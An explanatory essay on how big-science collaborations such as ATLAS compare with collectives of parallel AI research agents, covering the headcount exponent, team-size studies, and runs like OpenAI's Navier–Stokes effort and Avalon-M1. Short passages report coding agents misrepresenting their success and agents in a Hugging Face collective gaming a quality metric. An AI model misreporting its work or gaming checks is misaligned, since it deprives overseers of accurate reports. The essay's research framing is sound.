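# What big-science collaborations imply for collectives of parallel AI researchers

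## What is a thousand-person experiment, and what is a collective of AI researchers?

"Big science" is research that needs more equipment, money and people than any single university can supply. Particle physics is the best-known example. Its largest experiments take decades to plan, build and run. Each belongs to a collaboration, a research organisation of several thousand people in dozens of countries who share one detector and publish together in papers that can have thousands of authors.

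AI forecasters have a different kind of large research group in mind. A company with an AI system as good at research as a top human scientist could run as many copies at once as its computer chips allowed, and set them all to building better AI. Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought Research, thinks such a company could run thousands or millions of copies. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he estimates that the human researchers behind today's biggest advances may number only in the double digits. Forecasters use the word takeoff for the period in which AI would then go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and its length depends heavily on how much a very large group of copies could get done.

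The physics collaborations are the closest human precedent for a collective of AI researchers. Some of their habits come from doing research with thousands of workers, and would presumably reappear in any group of that size. Others exist because the workers are people, who each have a career, an employer and one brain.

### ATLAS

ATLAS is one of the large experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's Large Hadron Collider steers protons around a 27-kilometre underground ring and makes them collide. The ATLAS detector, 44 metres long, 25 metres across and about 7,000 tonnes, measures the particles that fly out of the collisions. These happen so often that the detector's electronics keep data from only one in 20,000.

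In *The ATLAS Experiment at CERN*, the CERN physicist Andreas Hoecker (2026) described the collaboration to a summit of open-source language model builders, as a guide for a large joint project of their own. ATLAS has about 6,000 members from 248 institutes in 41 countries, and about 2,900 of them are scientific authors. Hoecker also counts 1,200 doctoral students in physics and 1,300 engineers and technicians. Physicists held the first workshop on the Large Hadron Collider in 1984, the collaboration submitted its founding letter of intent in 1992, formal approval came in 1997, and the collider started in 2008. In 2012 ATLAS published its discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had sought for decades, in a paper that listed 2,932 authors alphabetically.

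Institutes, more than individual members, govern the collaboration. The lead researcher of each institute sits on a Collaboration Board, where every institute has one vote whatever its size. The board sets policy and elects the leadership. It also elects or endorses the people who run each detector system and each area of work, who together form an executive board. Hoecker says that such collaborations typically have no formal line management, so a project leader in ATLAS has to rely mostly on persuasion. For a major technical choice, he advises a collaboration to publish the criteria and the timetable before anyone argues for a particular option, because all members have to accept the result.

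Funding follows the same federal pattern. National funding agencies sign memoranda promising particular detector components, systems or services, and they pay cash only towards common items and running costs. A board of the agencies reviews progress and approves budgets, usually by consensus. Because the agencies mostly promise parts rather than cash, whoever promised a part tends to bear any cost overrun on it, but this has not always been enough. The original memoranda came to 475 million Swiss francs (at 1995 prices, for materials and industry work only), and the agencies had to find another 72 million, or 15 per cent more, to finish the detector. Running the experiment costs about 21 million francs a year, which the agencies split according to their author counts.

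Hoecker is an insider and meant his account as advice, so it leans towards what has worked, though it includes some failures. Groups that have put many person-years into rival designs find it painful to drop one when everyone decides by consensus, and he thinks expert reviewers too rarely recommend stopping a project that no longer makes sense. ATLAS gets thousands of people with different employers to build one machine, but its decisions are slow as a result.

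### A collective of AI researchers

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. A company can load the same weights onto as many chips as it can spare, and each running instance is a copy. People call a copy an agent when it is connected to tools that let it open files, write and run code or start an experiment.

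Besides its weights, a copy can draw only on its context, the text it can see at a given moment. A copy doing research might start with a page of instructions. It writes a command, the computer runs the command and adds the output to the context, and the copy uses that output to write its next command. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. The context has a maximum length, and when the run ends, anything that the copy or the surrounding software hasn't saved is lost.

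A collective is a group of such agents working in parallel on one research goal. The agents affect one another through text, either by sending messages, which software inserts into the recipient's context, or by using a shared memory of files, logs and message boards that every agent can read and write. In a simple arrangement, one agent splits a question into ten experiments and lists them in a file. Ten other agents each take a line, run the experiment and write the result beside it, and the first agent reads the results and decides what to try next. Adding an eleventh worker takes moments, whereas ATLAS took sixteen years to get from its letter of intent to its first beam.

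A single copy of an AI model can now sustain fairly long pieces of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the testing organisation METR found Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview able to work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, also gives some of the most detailed figures available on how many agents a laboratory uses. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company counted about 30,000 agents at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, all doing research and engineering. Much of that kind of work consists of adjusting a model's settings, running large numbers of tests and comparing the outputs. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries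 it out. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August.

The thirty thousand agents on Anthropic's platform are five times as numerous as the members of ATLAS, but they serve many separate projects, and people direct them. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that this means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work that Anthropic measured runs without people. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, similarly found that in a typical session the person makes most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the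 decisions about how to do it.

The headline number also overstates how much work is going on. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from Anthropic's study of its own workforce that agents' working hours outnumbered human hours by six to one in August. If 30,000 agents ran day and night while 3,500 employees worked 45-hour weeks, the ratio would be about 32 to one. Idle time may explain most of the gap. The same study found that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond, and removing that share would reduce the 32 to a little over six. The match could be a coincidence, since the figures come from different counts, but for now a running agent clearly amounts to much less than a full-time researcher. Runs in which hundreds or thousands of agents share a single problem give better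 evidence of how a collective behaves.

### What people assume about copies

Arguments about large numbers of AI researchers often assume that the copies are identical, share one memory and need no incentives. Each assumption is true in some sense today, and every comparison with a human group depends on which sense is meant.

Copies of one model have identical weights, so they share the same knowledge, skills and blind spots, which no two members of ATLAS do. They behave differently when their contexts differ. A copy told to find the flaws in a proof will write different things from a copy told to extend it. Even two copies with exactly the same context will usually drift apart within a few lines, because a model normally picks each piece of text by a weighted random draw. A laboratory can therefore give copies different jobs and get different attempts out of them, but it cannot, by changing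 the context alone, give one copy an education that the others lack. Where the shared training has left a mistake, many copies are likely to make it together, and researchers call these correlated errors.

The idea of a common memory is the one most likely to mislead, because nothing passes between copies through the weights while they run. If one copy finds that a data file is corrupt, the others learn of it only if the first writes it down and they read it. Reading takes up part of their limited context, and in a group of thousands no copy could read everything. Human employees at Anthropic have had a similar problem with unrecorded work. The workforce study, as Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes it, calls work done in unlogged meetings and private messages "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Unlike a physics collaboration, an AI laboratory can train the model further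 on what some copies have learned and load the new weights everywhere, so that every copy has the lesson at once. But this takes a separate training process and does not happen automatically as the copies work.

A copy draws no salary and has no career to protect, so the rewards that keep a physicist working on a small component for ten years have no obvious role. Its goals come from its training and instructions, so developers can shape them far more directly than any collaboration can shape its members' ambitions. Training does not always produce the goals developers wanted, however. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2 per cent of them. A collective may not need promotions and prizes, but it may still need a way to check that its workers have finished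 the tasks they report as finished.

### The headcount exponent

How much faster does research go when the number of researchers rises? Economists often describe the answer with a single number, the headcount exponent, which they write as the Greek letter λ (lambda). The rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ:

rate of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

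If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, each added researcher helps less than the one before, because people duplicate one another's work, spend time keeping one another informed, or wait for the same equipment. If a field gets 100 times as many researchers, all as good as the existing ones, it moves 63 times as fast at λ = 0.9, 10 times as fast at λ = 0.5, and about 4 times as fast at λ = 0.3.

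The gap widens as the number of researchers grows, and takeoff forecasts involve very large numbers. If a million AI copies of equal ability replace 100 human researchers, headcount rises 10,000-fold. A forecaster who uses λ = 0.9 then gets progress about 4,000 times as fast, and one who uses 0.3 gets about 16 times, even if they agree on how capable the AI is and when it will arrive. Published forecasts differ by about this much, though λ is only one of several reasons. Transformer cites interviews with AI researchers that put the speed-up at between 2 and 20 times, and estimates such as Davidson's that allow for a thousand-fold gain in capabilities within a year. Getting from λ to a full forecast takes a larger growth model, which also accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find as a field advances.

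The exponent describes the effect of adding workers, which is easily confused with the effect of making each worker faster. A recent dispute is about speed. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through higher staff productivity would take a gain of about 40-fold, ten times the roughly fourfold gain it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses in its reply, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that making researchers about 5 times as fast would be enough, and puts the figure implied by another group's forecasting model at around 8. Speed ought to be worth more than headcount, since one person working five times as fast doesn't have to brief anyone. Because informed estimates for speed range from 5 to 40, there is little reason to expect a settled value for the headcount exponent.

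The recent record of the AI laboratories isn't enough to calculate λ either. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic now develops its AI systems around twice as quickly as it did a year ago. The independent analysis behind that figure, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even a precise figure would not be enough, because Anthropic's staff grew over the same year and its agents do not yet match its researchers, so nobody knows how much its research effort rose. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington policy institute IFP, takes a similar view of the wider evidence. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated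 AI research, but describes the amount of acceleration this would cause as "less understood". Any estimate of λ has to start with human researchers, whose numbers have grown for a century and who have left records of what that growth produced.

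## Do more human researchers produce proportionally more research?

The headcount exponent comes from a model of economic growth that the American economist Charles Jones published in the 1990s. Earlier models implied that a country with more researchers would grow faster. The United States had been adding researchers for decades, and its growth rate had hardly moved. Jones allowed for this by making the arrival of new ideas depend on the number of researchers (R) and on the level that technology has already reached (A):

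rate of new ideas ∝ R^λ × A^φ

Jones called the shortfall when λ is below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect, because researchers working at the same time often pursue the same result, and whoever finds it second adds little. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that factories don't have this problem. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice, whereas two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one.

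The other exponent, φ (phi), describes how past discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if they help, for instance by supplying better tools, and negative if earlier researchers have already taken the easy ideas. Even at φ = 0, a constant flow of ideas adds a smaller and smaller percentage to a growing stock, so a given percentage growth rate gets harder to keep up.

### Why the historical record does not settle λ

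Economists can observe how fast the number of researchers grew and how fast technology improved. They have to estimate two exponents from those two growth rates, and many pairs fit equally well.

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and technology improves by a steady 2 per cent a year (round numbers chosen for illustration). Each year the extra researchers push the growth rate of technology up by 4 × λ per cent, and the higher level of technology pulls it down by 2 × (1 − φ) per cent. Because the growth rate is steady, these effects must cancel, so λ must be half of 1 − φ. All three pairs of λ and φ in the table below meet that condition, but they give very different answers if the number of researchers suddenly rises 10,000-fold, from 100 people to a million AI copies.

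| λ | φ | Immediate speed-up | Time for technology to improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 10,000 times | about three months |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 times | a little over four years |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 10 times | about twenty years |

At the old pace, a tenfold improvement would have taken 115 years. The calculation leaves out any further improvement in the AI researchers, which would shorten all three durations.

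In all three cases, if headcount keeps growing at 4 per cent from its new level, technology eventually becomes about 100 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. A forecaster can therefore use the historical record to estimate how far a larger research workforce would eventually get, but can learn very little from it about how soon. To estimate the exponents separately, an economist would want the number of researchers to jump while the difficulty of the problems stayed the same. Research workforces mostly grow slowly, and a war or a space programme that enlarges one quickly also changes what its members work on.

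### Large and small teams in science

Comparing large and small teams from the same period might avoid this difficulty, because they face the same stock of knowledge. The best-known comparison is by Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2019. They examined how later work cited each of more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014.

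Their main measure, the disruption index, divides later papers into those that cite the paper but none of its references (a), those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references (b), and those that cite the references but not the paper (c). The index is (a − b) / (a + b + c), which runs from −1 to 1. A high score suggests that the paper displaced earlier work, and a low score suggests that it developed that work. Wu and colleagues contrast two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One, by Per Bak and colleagues, introduced self-organised criticality, and most later authors cited it without its predecessors. The other reported an experimental Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had already described. It helped to win a Nobel Prize, but later authors nearly always cited it together with the earlier work.

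Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software as teams grew from one person to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, and 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Because scientists in large teams may differ from others, Wu and colleagues also compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and allowed for topic, and nearly two thirds of the effect remained. If the pattern carried over to AI, a huge collective might improve existing methods quickly but seldom find new ones.

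Critics have focused on the index itself. A paper with a = 10, b = 4 and c = 6 scores 0.3. If it had cited twenty more references, three of the ten papers in the first group might also cite one of the additions, as might forty other papers that don't cite the original. The counts would then be 7, 7 and 46, and the score would drop to zero, although the paper's findings would be the same. Large teams tend to cite more references, which lowers their scores.

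Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), controlled for the growth of citations over time and found that disruption rose weakly with team size, by only 0.09 of a standard deviation between a team of two and a team of 25. Lin, Li and Wu, in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), replied that their critics had counted citations for only five years, while papers by small teams often take a decade to get noticed. They reran the critics' regression on papers from six years and found that small teams were again more disruptive once their papers had at least ten years to collect citations.

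Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the matter by running 320 regressions, which covered every combination of the two sides' choices. Large teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 of them. Of the 60 regressions they thought most defensible, all of which compared papers by the same author, 58 gave that result and none gave the opposite. But even the largest effect among the 60 was less than 2 per cent of a standard deviation per extra team member, and they doubted that it had much practical relevance.

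In the newest challenge, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) took 47 million papers and deleted references at random until teams of every size had similar reference lists. Larger teams then came out as more disruptive whether citations were counted for two years or for thirty, so this challenge is harder to answer with a longer citation window. Huang and Xie also built a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. To check it, they compared papers that had won prizes or other expert recognition with ordinary ones. Depending on the list of honours, the new index ranked the recognised paper higher in 94 to 98 per cent of random pairs, against 26 to 79 per cent for the old index. The average score on the new index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Huang and Xie make no causal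 claim, and able or well-funded scientists may be more likely to join large teams.

Researchers still dispute whether small teams produce more or less disruptive papers than large ones, and most careful estimates of the effect are small. The claim that small teams disrupt is therefore too uncertain to use in a forecast about AI. Even a firm result would tell us little about λ, because the disruption index scores a finished paper and ignores the work that went into it. If ten people spend a year on one paper, the index doesn't count the several papers they might have written separately.

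### Open-source software

Software offers a better record of effort, because open-source projects log every commit (a saved batch of changes) with the contributor's name and the date. Two groups of researchers at ETH Zurich used these logs to study how output grows with the number of developers, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 software projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors each. On average, the number of commits in a five-day window rose with the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so doubling the group multiplied output by about 2.5. They suggested that one person's change may prompt others to respond, or that a larger group is more likely to include one of the few people who write a huge share of the code. The second explanation requires no cooperation, but it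 does require contributors to differ enormously, and copies with the same weights presumably would not.

Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, examined 58 large software projects with more than 30,000 developers between them and found that in every project, output per developer fell as the team grew. They measured output by how much text each commit changed, arguing that commits tend to get smaller as teams grow, so counting them overstates what large teams produce. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, summarise the results as showing that the amount of code each active developer changed was proportional to team size to the power −0.36, so doubling the team would cut it by about 22 per cent. Team size explained only 8 per cent of the variation, though, so the exponent is a poor guide to any particular project.

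Both sides at first blamed their disagreement on the choice of projects, since most of Sornette's had fewer than 50 contributors and all of Scholtes's had more. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this by applying each method to the other side's projects. Sornette's method showed output growing faster than the team in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, while Scholtes's method showed it growing more slowly than the team in 130 of Sornette's 159 traceable projects. The method evidently mattered more than the choice of projects.

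Gut and Goldman found biases in both Sornette's and Scholtes's methods. They could reproduce Sornette's averages only by discarding every period in which the relationship between team size and output was not statistically significant, which removes the weakest slopes. Scholtes's method included each project's first weeks on the hosting site GitHub, when one or two people may upload code they had written earlier, and this makes small teams look far more productive than they are. Correcting both methods and applying them to all the projects roughly halved the disagreement. The two studies also define a team differently. Sornette counted people who were active in the same five days, while Scholtes counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days. A rush before a release would raise both the number of active people and the work each of them does, so larger groups could look more productive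 even if their size was not the cause.

Still, the two camps disagree less about large projects than their headline results suggest. Sornette and colleagues found the faster-than-proportional growth mainly in projects of up to 30 or 40 developers. Gut and Goldman cite later work building on Scholtes's that found slight gains from size below 20 contributors and losses above. A study of more than 4,000 industrial software projects, which Scholtes and colleagues review, also concluded that "doubling the team size does not halve the time required". For software projects with more than a few dozen people, an exponent below 1 looks likely, but estimates of its value vary greatly with the method.

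### Experiments with thousands of members

None of this evidence covers collaborations as large as ATLAS. The top category in Huang and Xie's data is ten or more authors, which groups a ten-person paper with the Higgs discovery paper and its 2,932 authors. Petersen and colleagues stop at 25. A direct study would need many experiments that address similar questions with workforces of very different sizes. ATLAS and CMS, its sister experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, are the obvious pair to compare, but both have thousands of members, and two collaborations of similar size cannot show how output changes as a collaboration grows.

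Physicists also choose a collaboration's size to fit the project. They start with the detector the accelerator needs, then recruit enough institutes to pay for it, build it and run it. Even Wu and colleagues, who champion small teams, accept that massive experiments need the coordination and lobbying power of a whole community. If harder projects attract more people, output per head will look low in large groups even where each extra person was well worth having. If more promising projects attract more people, comparing groups by size will instead overstate what the extra people contribute.

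Research output is hard to count when every member of a collaboration signs the same papers. Suppose a collaboration of 3,000 authors publishes 100 papers a year, all signed by everyone. If each author gets full credit for every paper, each produces 100 papers a year. If credit is divided equally, each produces one thirtieth of a paper a year, less than many graduate students produce alone. Neither calculation would show whether adding another 500 authors had made the physics go faster.

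Much of the work at ATLAS isn't the kind of research that matters for a takeoff forecast. Many members are engineers and technicians, and the physicists also spend time building, calibrating and monitoring the detector. Some of this work divides almost perfectly, since two people can test twice as many sensors as one, but thinking of the next analysis may not divide nearly as well. Because the collaboration's papers depend on both kinds of work, neither a low number of papers per member nor a great discovery shows how well large numbers of people think in parallel.

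### What a forecaster can use

The human record gives forecasters decent grounds to set λ below 1. The duplicated-work argument applies to any researchers who can have the same idea, and evidence from the larger software projects mostly supports it. The human record also limits which values of λ and φ can be combined. If a forecaster takes φ from a study that assumed λ = 1 and then lowers λ to 0.3 to be cautious, the model no longer fits the historical data used to estimate φ.

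It gives no good reason to apply one exponent from 100 researchers to a million. That is more than thirteen doublings, and under the usual formula each one multiplies progress by the same factor. Trammell finds this implausible, and gives the example of engineers pouring into a robot factory. However many arrive, the factory won't double its productivity within ten minutes, because people have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. He proposes that there is a limit to how much research effort can be useful at any moment. The limit depends on parallelisation technology, his term for the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. If he is right, λ could be fairly high over the range that economists have observed and then fall towards zero.

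Estimates of the return to adding human researchers may also be too low or too high for AI. A growing profession may have to recruit less able people and spend years training them, which would lower the measured return. A company copying its best AI researcher would avoid both problems. But human researchers have different educations and are spread across thousands of fields, so a laboratory that points a million copies of one model at a single goal could get far more duplicated work than any human profession has had. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a forecaster who uses a human estimate should treat it as the middle of a wide range.

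Trammell suggests a more direct measurement, in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined research problem for the same amount of time. The problem would be equally hard for every group, so any shortfall from proportional progress would come from working in parallel. This experiment would be slow and very expensive with human scientists, but the number of AI copies is easy to change. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) has already compared one agent with groups of up to nine that share the same weights.

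## What has happened when many AI agents worked on one problem?

The Avalon-M1 teams are far smaller than the largest group on record, which had about ten thousand agents. The people who ran that group wanted to solve a famous mathematical problem, so they had little reason to try again with fewer agents.

### OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years mathematicians could not say whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by a collective of AI agents that a singularity can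 form. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and spins ever faster while its energy stays finite.

The effort began on 1 September 2026, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. Since late August they had been training a new model, which they call significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. They set copies of it to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other hard questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The researchers put them in groups of various sizes, and agents could message others in their own group.

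The official version of the problem has four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. Statements A and B say that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D say that it can break down. The researchers gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The eventual proof established C, and with it D, so the groups given A and B had spent their time on statements that it did not establish.

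The turning point was a result about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. The researchers had included this question because they thought it was easier. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity even without an outside force. The result surprised the researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and added the Euler result to those agents' instructions. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became ready during the run.

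The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof, which ran about 10,000 agents at once, had received such guidance. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

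People therefore still decided which problems the agents should work on and when to change course. They could redirect the agents far more freely than a project leader at ATLAS, who has to rely on persuasion.

OpenAI reports that agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, whether it is reasoning or writing to another agent. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens for each message. If messages averaged 200 tokens, which is a guess, they made up less than half a per cent of what the agents wrote. If all the messages came from the 10,000 agents in the successful group, each agent sent one about every twenty minutes.

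That understates the work of communicating, because output tokens measure only writing, and every recipient also has to read the message. If each of the 10,000 agents had read all 2.7 million messages, each would have taken in 540 million tokens, roughly forty times as many as it wrote. Most messages must have reached only a small part of the group, but OpenAI does not describe what determined which agents read which messages.

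The agents seem to have been busy for most of the 88 hours. The 130 billion tokens average 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents. Writing that many would take about 72 hours at 50 tokens a second, the speed Zarov and colleagues assume in timing calculations for their own model. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI has not published its model's speed and other groups must have produced some of the tokens. Anthropic's agents, by comparison, spent most of their session time waiting for people.

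Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost of the computing at several million dollars. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens from the whole effort would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

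None of these figures shows how much each agent added. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI attempted no single-agent run on the problem. OpenAI also published no comparison with, say, 1,000 agents working under the same conditions. Those 1,000 agents would have needed 880 hours (more than a month) if λ were 1, or about 175 hours (a week) if λ were 0.3. The one successful run is compatible with both values, and also with the possibility that 1,000 agents would never have found the proof. The Euler result doesn't help, because the 100 agents that produced it had an easier problem and an earlier version of the model, while the later run could build on their result.

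The agents also had a narrower job than the problem's 90-year history suggests. According to Quanta Magazine, they relied heavily on the work of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build a singularity by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. The prize problem requires a smooth outside force, but the combined force in their construction was not smooth. The agents had to find a similar construction with a smooth force.

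A much smaller team, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and Codex, Willison writes. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI's effort benefited from this work. OpenAI's agents overtook the pair within days, but this doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because OpenAI had a stronger model and its researchers had already heard that somebody had succeeded.

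OpenAI's choice of problem also matters. More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the researchers moved agents towards whichever problem seemed most likely to be solved. Their announcement contains no solution to any of the other open Millennium problems. An estimate of what large collectives can do that uses only the 88 hours leaves out the computation used on failed attempts.

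### A public collective with many owners

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a smaller collective with Google's Gemma team, and anyone could enter an agent. Over six days, more than 100 agents tried to make one of Google's small Gemma models produce text faster. They shared a file store and a message board, posted more than 1,300 messages, and submitted almost 500 solutions. The fastest solution raised the model's speed from roughly 100 tokens a second to 492.

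That record overstates what the group achieved. Submissions had to keep one statistical measure of text quality within a limit. The fastest submission did so but lost 15 points on one test of knowledge and reasoning and 40 points on another. Some agents noticed others exploiting the measure, reported it on the message board and called for stricter tests. The best submission that preserved the model's quality reached 315 tokens a second.

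The organisers also found that the agents quickly settled on a few kinds of optimisation and neglected others, although they had different owners and did not all use the same model. One possible cause is that each new agent read the growing message board and picked up the topics already on it. Nobody gave a single agent the same six days, so we don't know whether the group did better than one agent would have, or by how much.

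### Teams of up to a hundred copies of Claude

In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released in September 2026, Anthropic tried teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks. According to Zarov and colleagues' summary, scores rose with team size, but with diminishing returns.

This is better evidence on headcount than the Navier–Stokes run, but a score doesn't measure the rate of progress. Suppose a task has a hundred parts, ranging from easy to nearly impossible. A team that works ten times as fast as one agent will finish the easy parts much sooner but get stuck on the same hard ones, so its final score may be only slightly higher. Scores can therefore show diminishing returns even when λ is high. Estimating λ would require knowing how long each team took to reach the same score.

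Zarov and colleagues also describe how the hundred agents organised themselves when they had only messaging tools. On tasks that involved writing mathematics in Lean, about a dozen helpers became intermediate leaders between the main leader and the rest, roughly one for every seven of the others. On a knowledge-base task, the same model kept a flat team. This is probably because the parts of a formal proof depend on one another, whereas agents can write many knowledge-base entries separately. The tests do not establish this explanation.

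The copies in these teams were still less capable than the researchers that takeoff forecasts assume. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. More capable copies might gain less from working together. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and others that compared five ways of arranging agents across 260 configurations, with the same tools and computing power. It found that the gain from coordination shrank as the single agent got stronger. They also cite Qian and others, who linked more than a thousand agents and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve, climbing and then leveling off.

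### Avalon-M1: one to nine agents

The most detailed measurements come from a much weaker model, Avalon-M1-Mini, which the AI company General Reasoning trained to work in teams. One copy of the model acts as chief executive. It reads the task, decides which specialists to hire, and writes each a role description, such as "Data Engineer". The specialists are also copies of the model. For the main tests, Zarov and colleagues capped the number of specialists at zero, two, four or eight, so teams had at most one, three, five or nine agents.

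The agents share a workspace of files, an archive for longer documents and a message board with a channel for each topic. An agent can receive every post in a channel, see only a snippet of each, or mute the channel. It can also read a teammate's complete record of work. An agent sees new messages only when it starts its next turn.

The company trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores on tasks. The whole team shared one score. Each attempt had a time limit, which rose during training from two hours to just over five, so teams that divided the work well could achieve more. Teams also lost points if they hired fewer specialists than they were allowed, so their size reflects what the experimenters wanted to study. The model might otherwise have chosen smaller teams.

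Zarov and colleagues compared the nine-agent team with two alternatives on 12 sets of test tasks. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the team. In the other, eight agents worked separately and a further copy picked one of their answers. All three did better than an ordinary single agent, by similar margins. The team finished in about a third of the time that the single agent took to match its token count, and in under 60 per cent of the time that the eight separate agents took. On one set of software repair tasks, the team averaged 46 minutes and the single agent that matched its token count averaged 187.

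Nine agents that take a third of the time are working three times as fast as one, which corresponds to λ = 0.5 because 9^0.5 = 3. The conversion is rough because the scores were similar but not equal, and the single agent had to continue after it would normally have stopped. The times also come from a calculation that assumes fixed reading and writing speeds, which removes the effect of server load but may not match any real server.

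Teams helped more on some tasks than on others. On a benchmark of professional work, the score rose with every increase in team size, from 21 per cent for one agent to 37 per cent for nine. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the score rose from 24 per cent for one agent to 45 per cent for five, then fell to 39 per cent for nine. On the software repair tasks, three agents did best, and nine did worse than one.

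Training also mattered. Zarov and colleagues ran the same tests on two other models that had not been trained to work in this kind of team. Avalon-M1-Mini scored 3.6 points higher on average as a nine-agent team than as a single agent, while the other two scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower. Those two may simply have struggled with unfamiliar software. Either way, the same number of copies can help or hurt depending on their tools and training, as one would expect from Trammell's idea of parallelisation technology.

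EdgeBench, a collection of open-ended research and engineering problems, is the test closest to what a collective of AI researchers would do. Zarov and colleagues used 49 of its problems, gave each team up to 12 hours, and ran every problem four times at every team size. They tracked each team's best score so far, so they could compare progress at any moment. The single agent led for about the first 24 minutes, while the teams were hiring and planning. After 12 hours, the single agent had scored 18.5 per cent, the three-agent teams 19.2, the five-agent teams 19.8 and the nine-agent teams 18.1.

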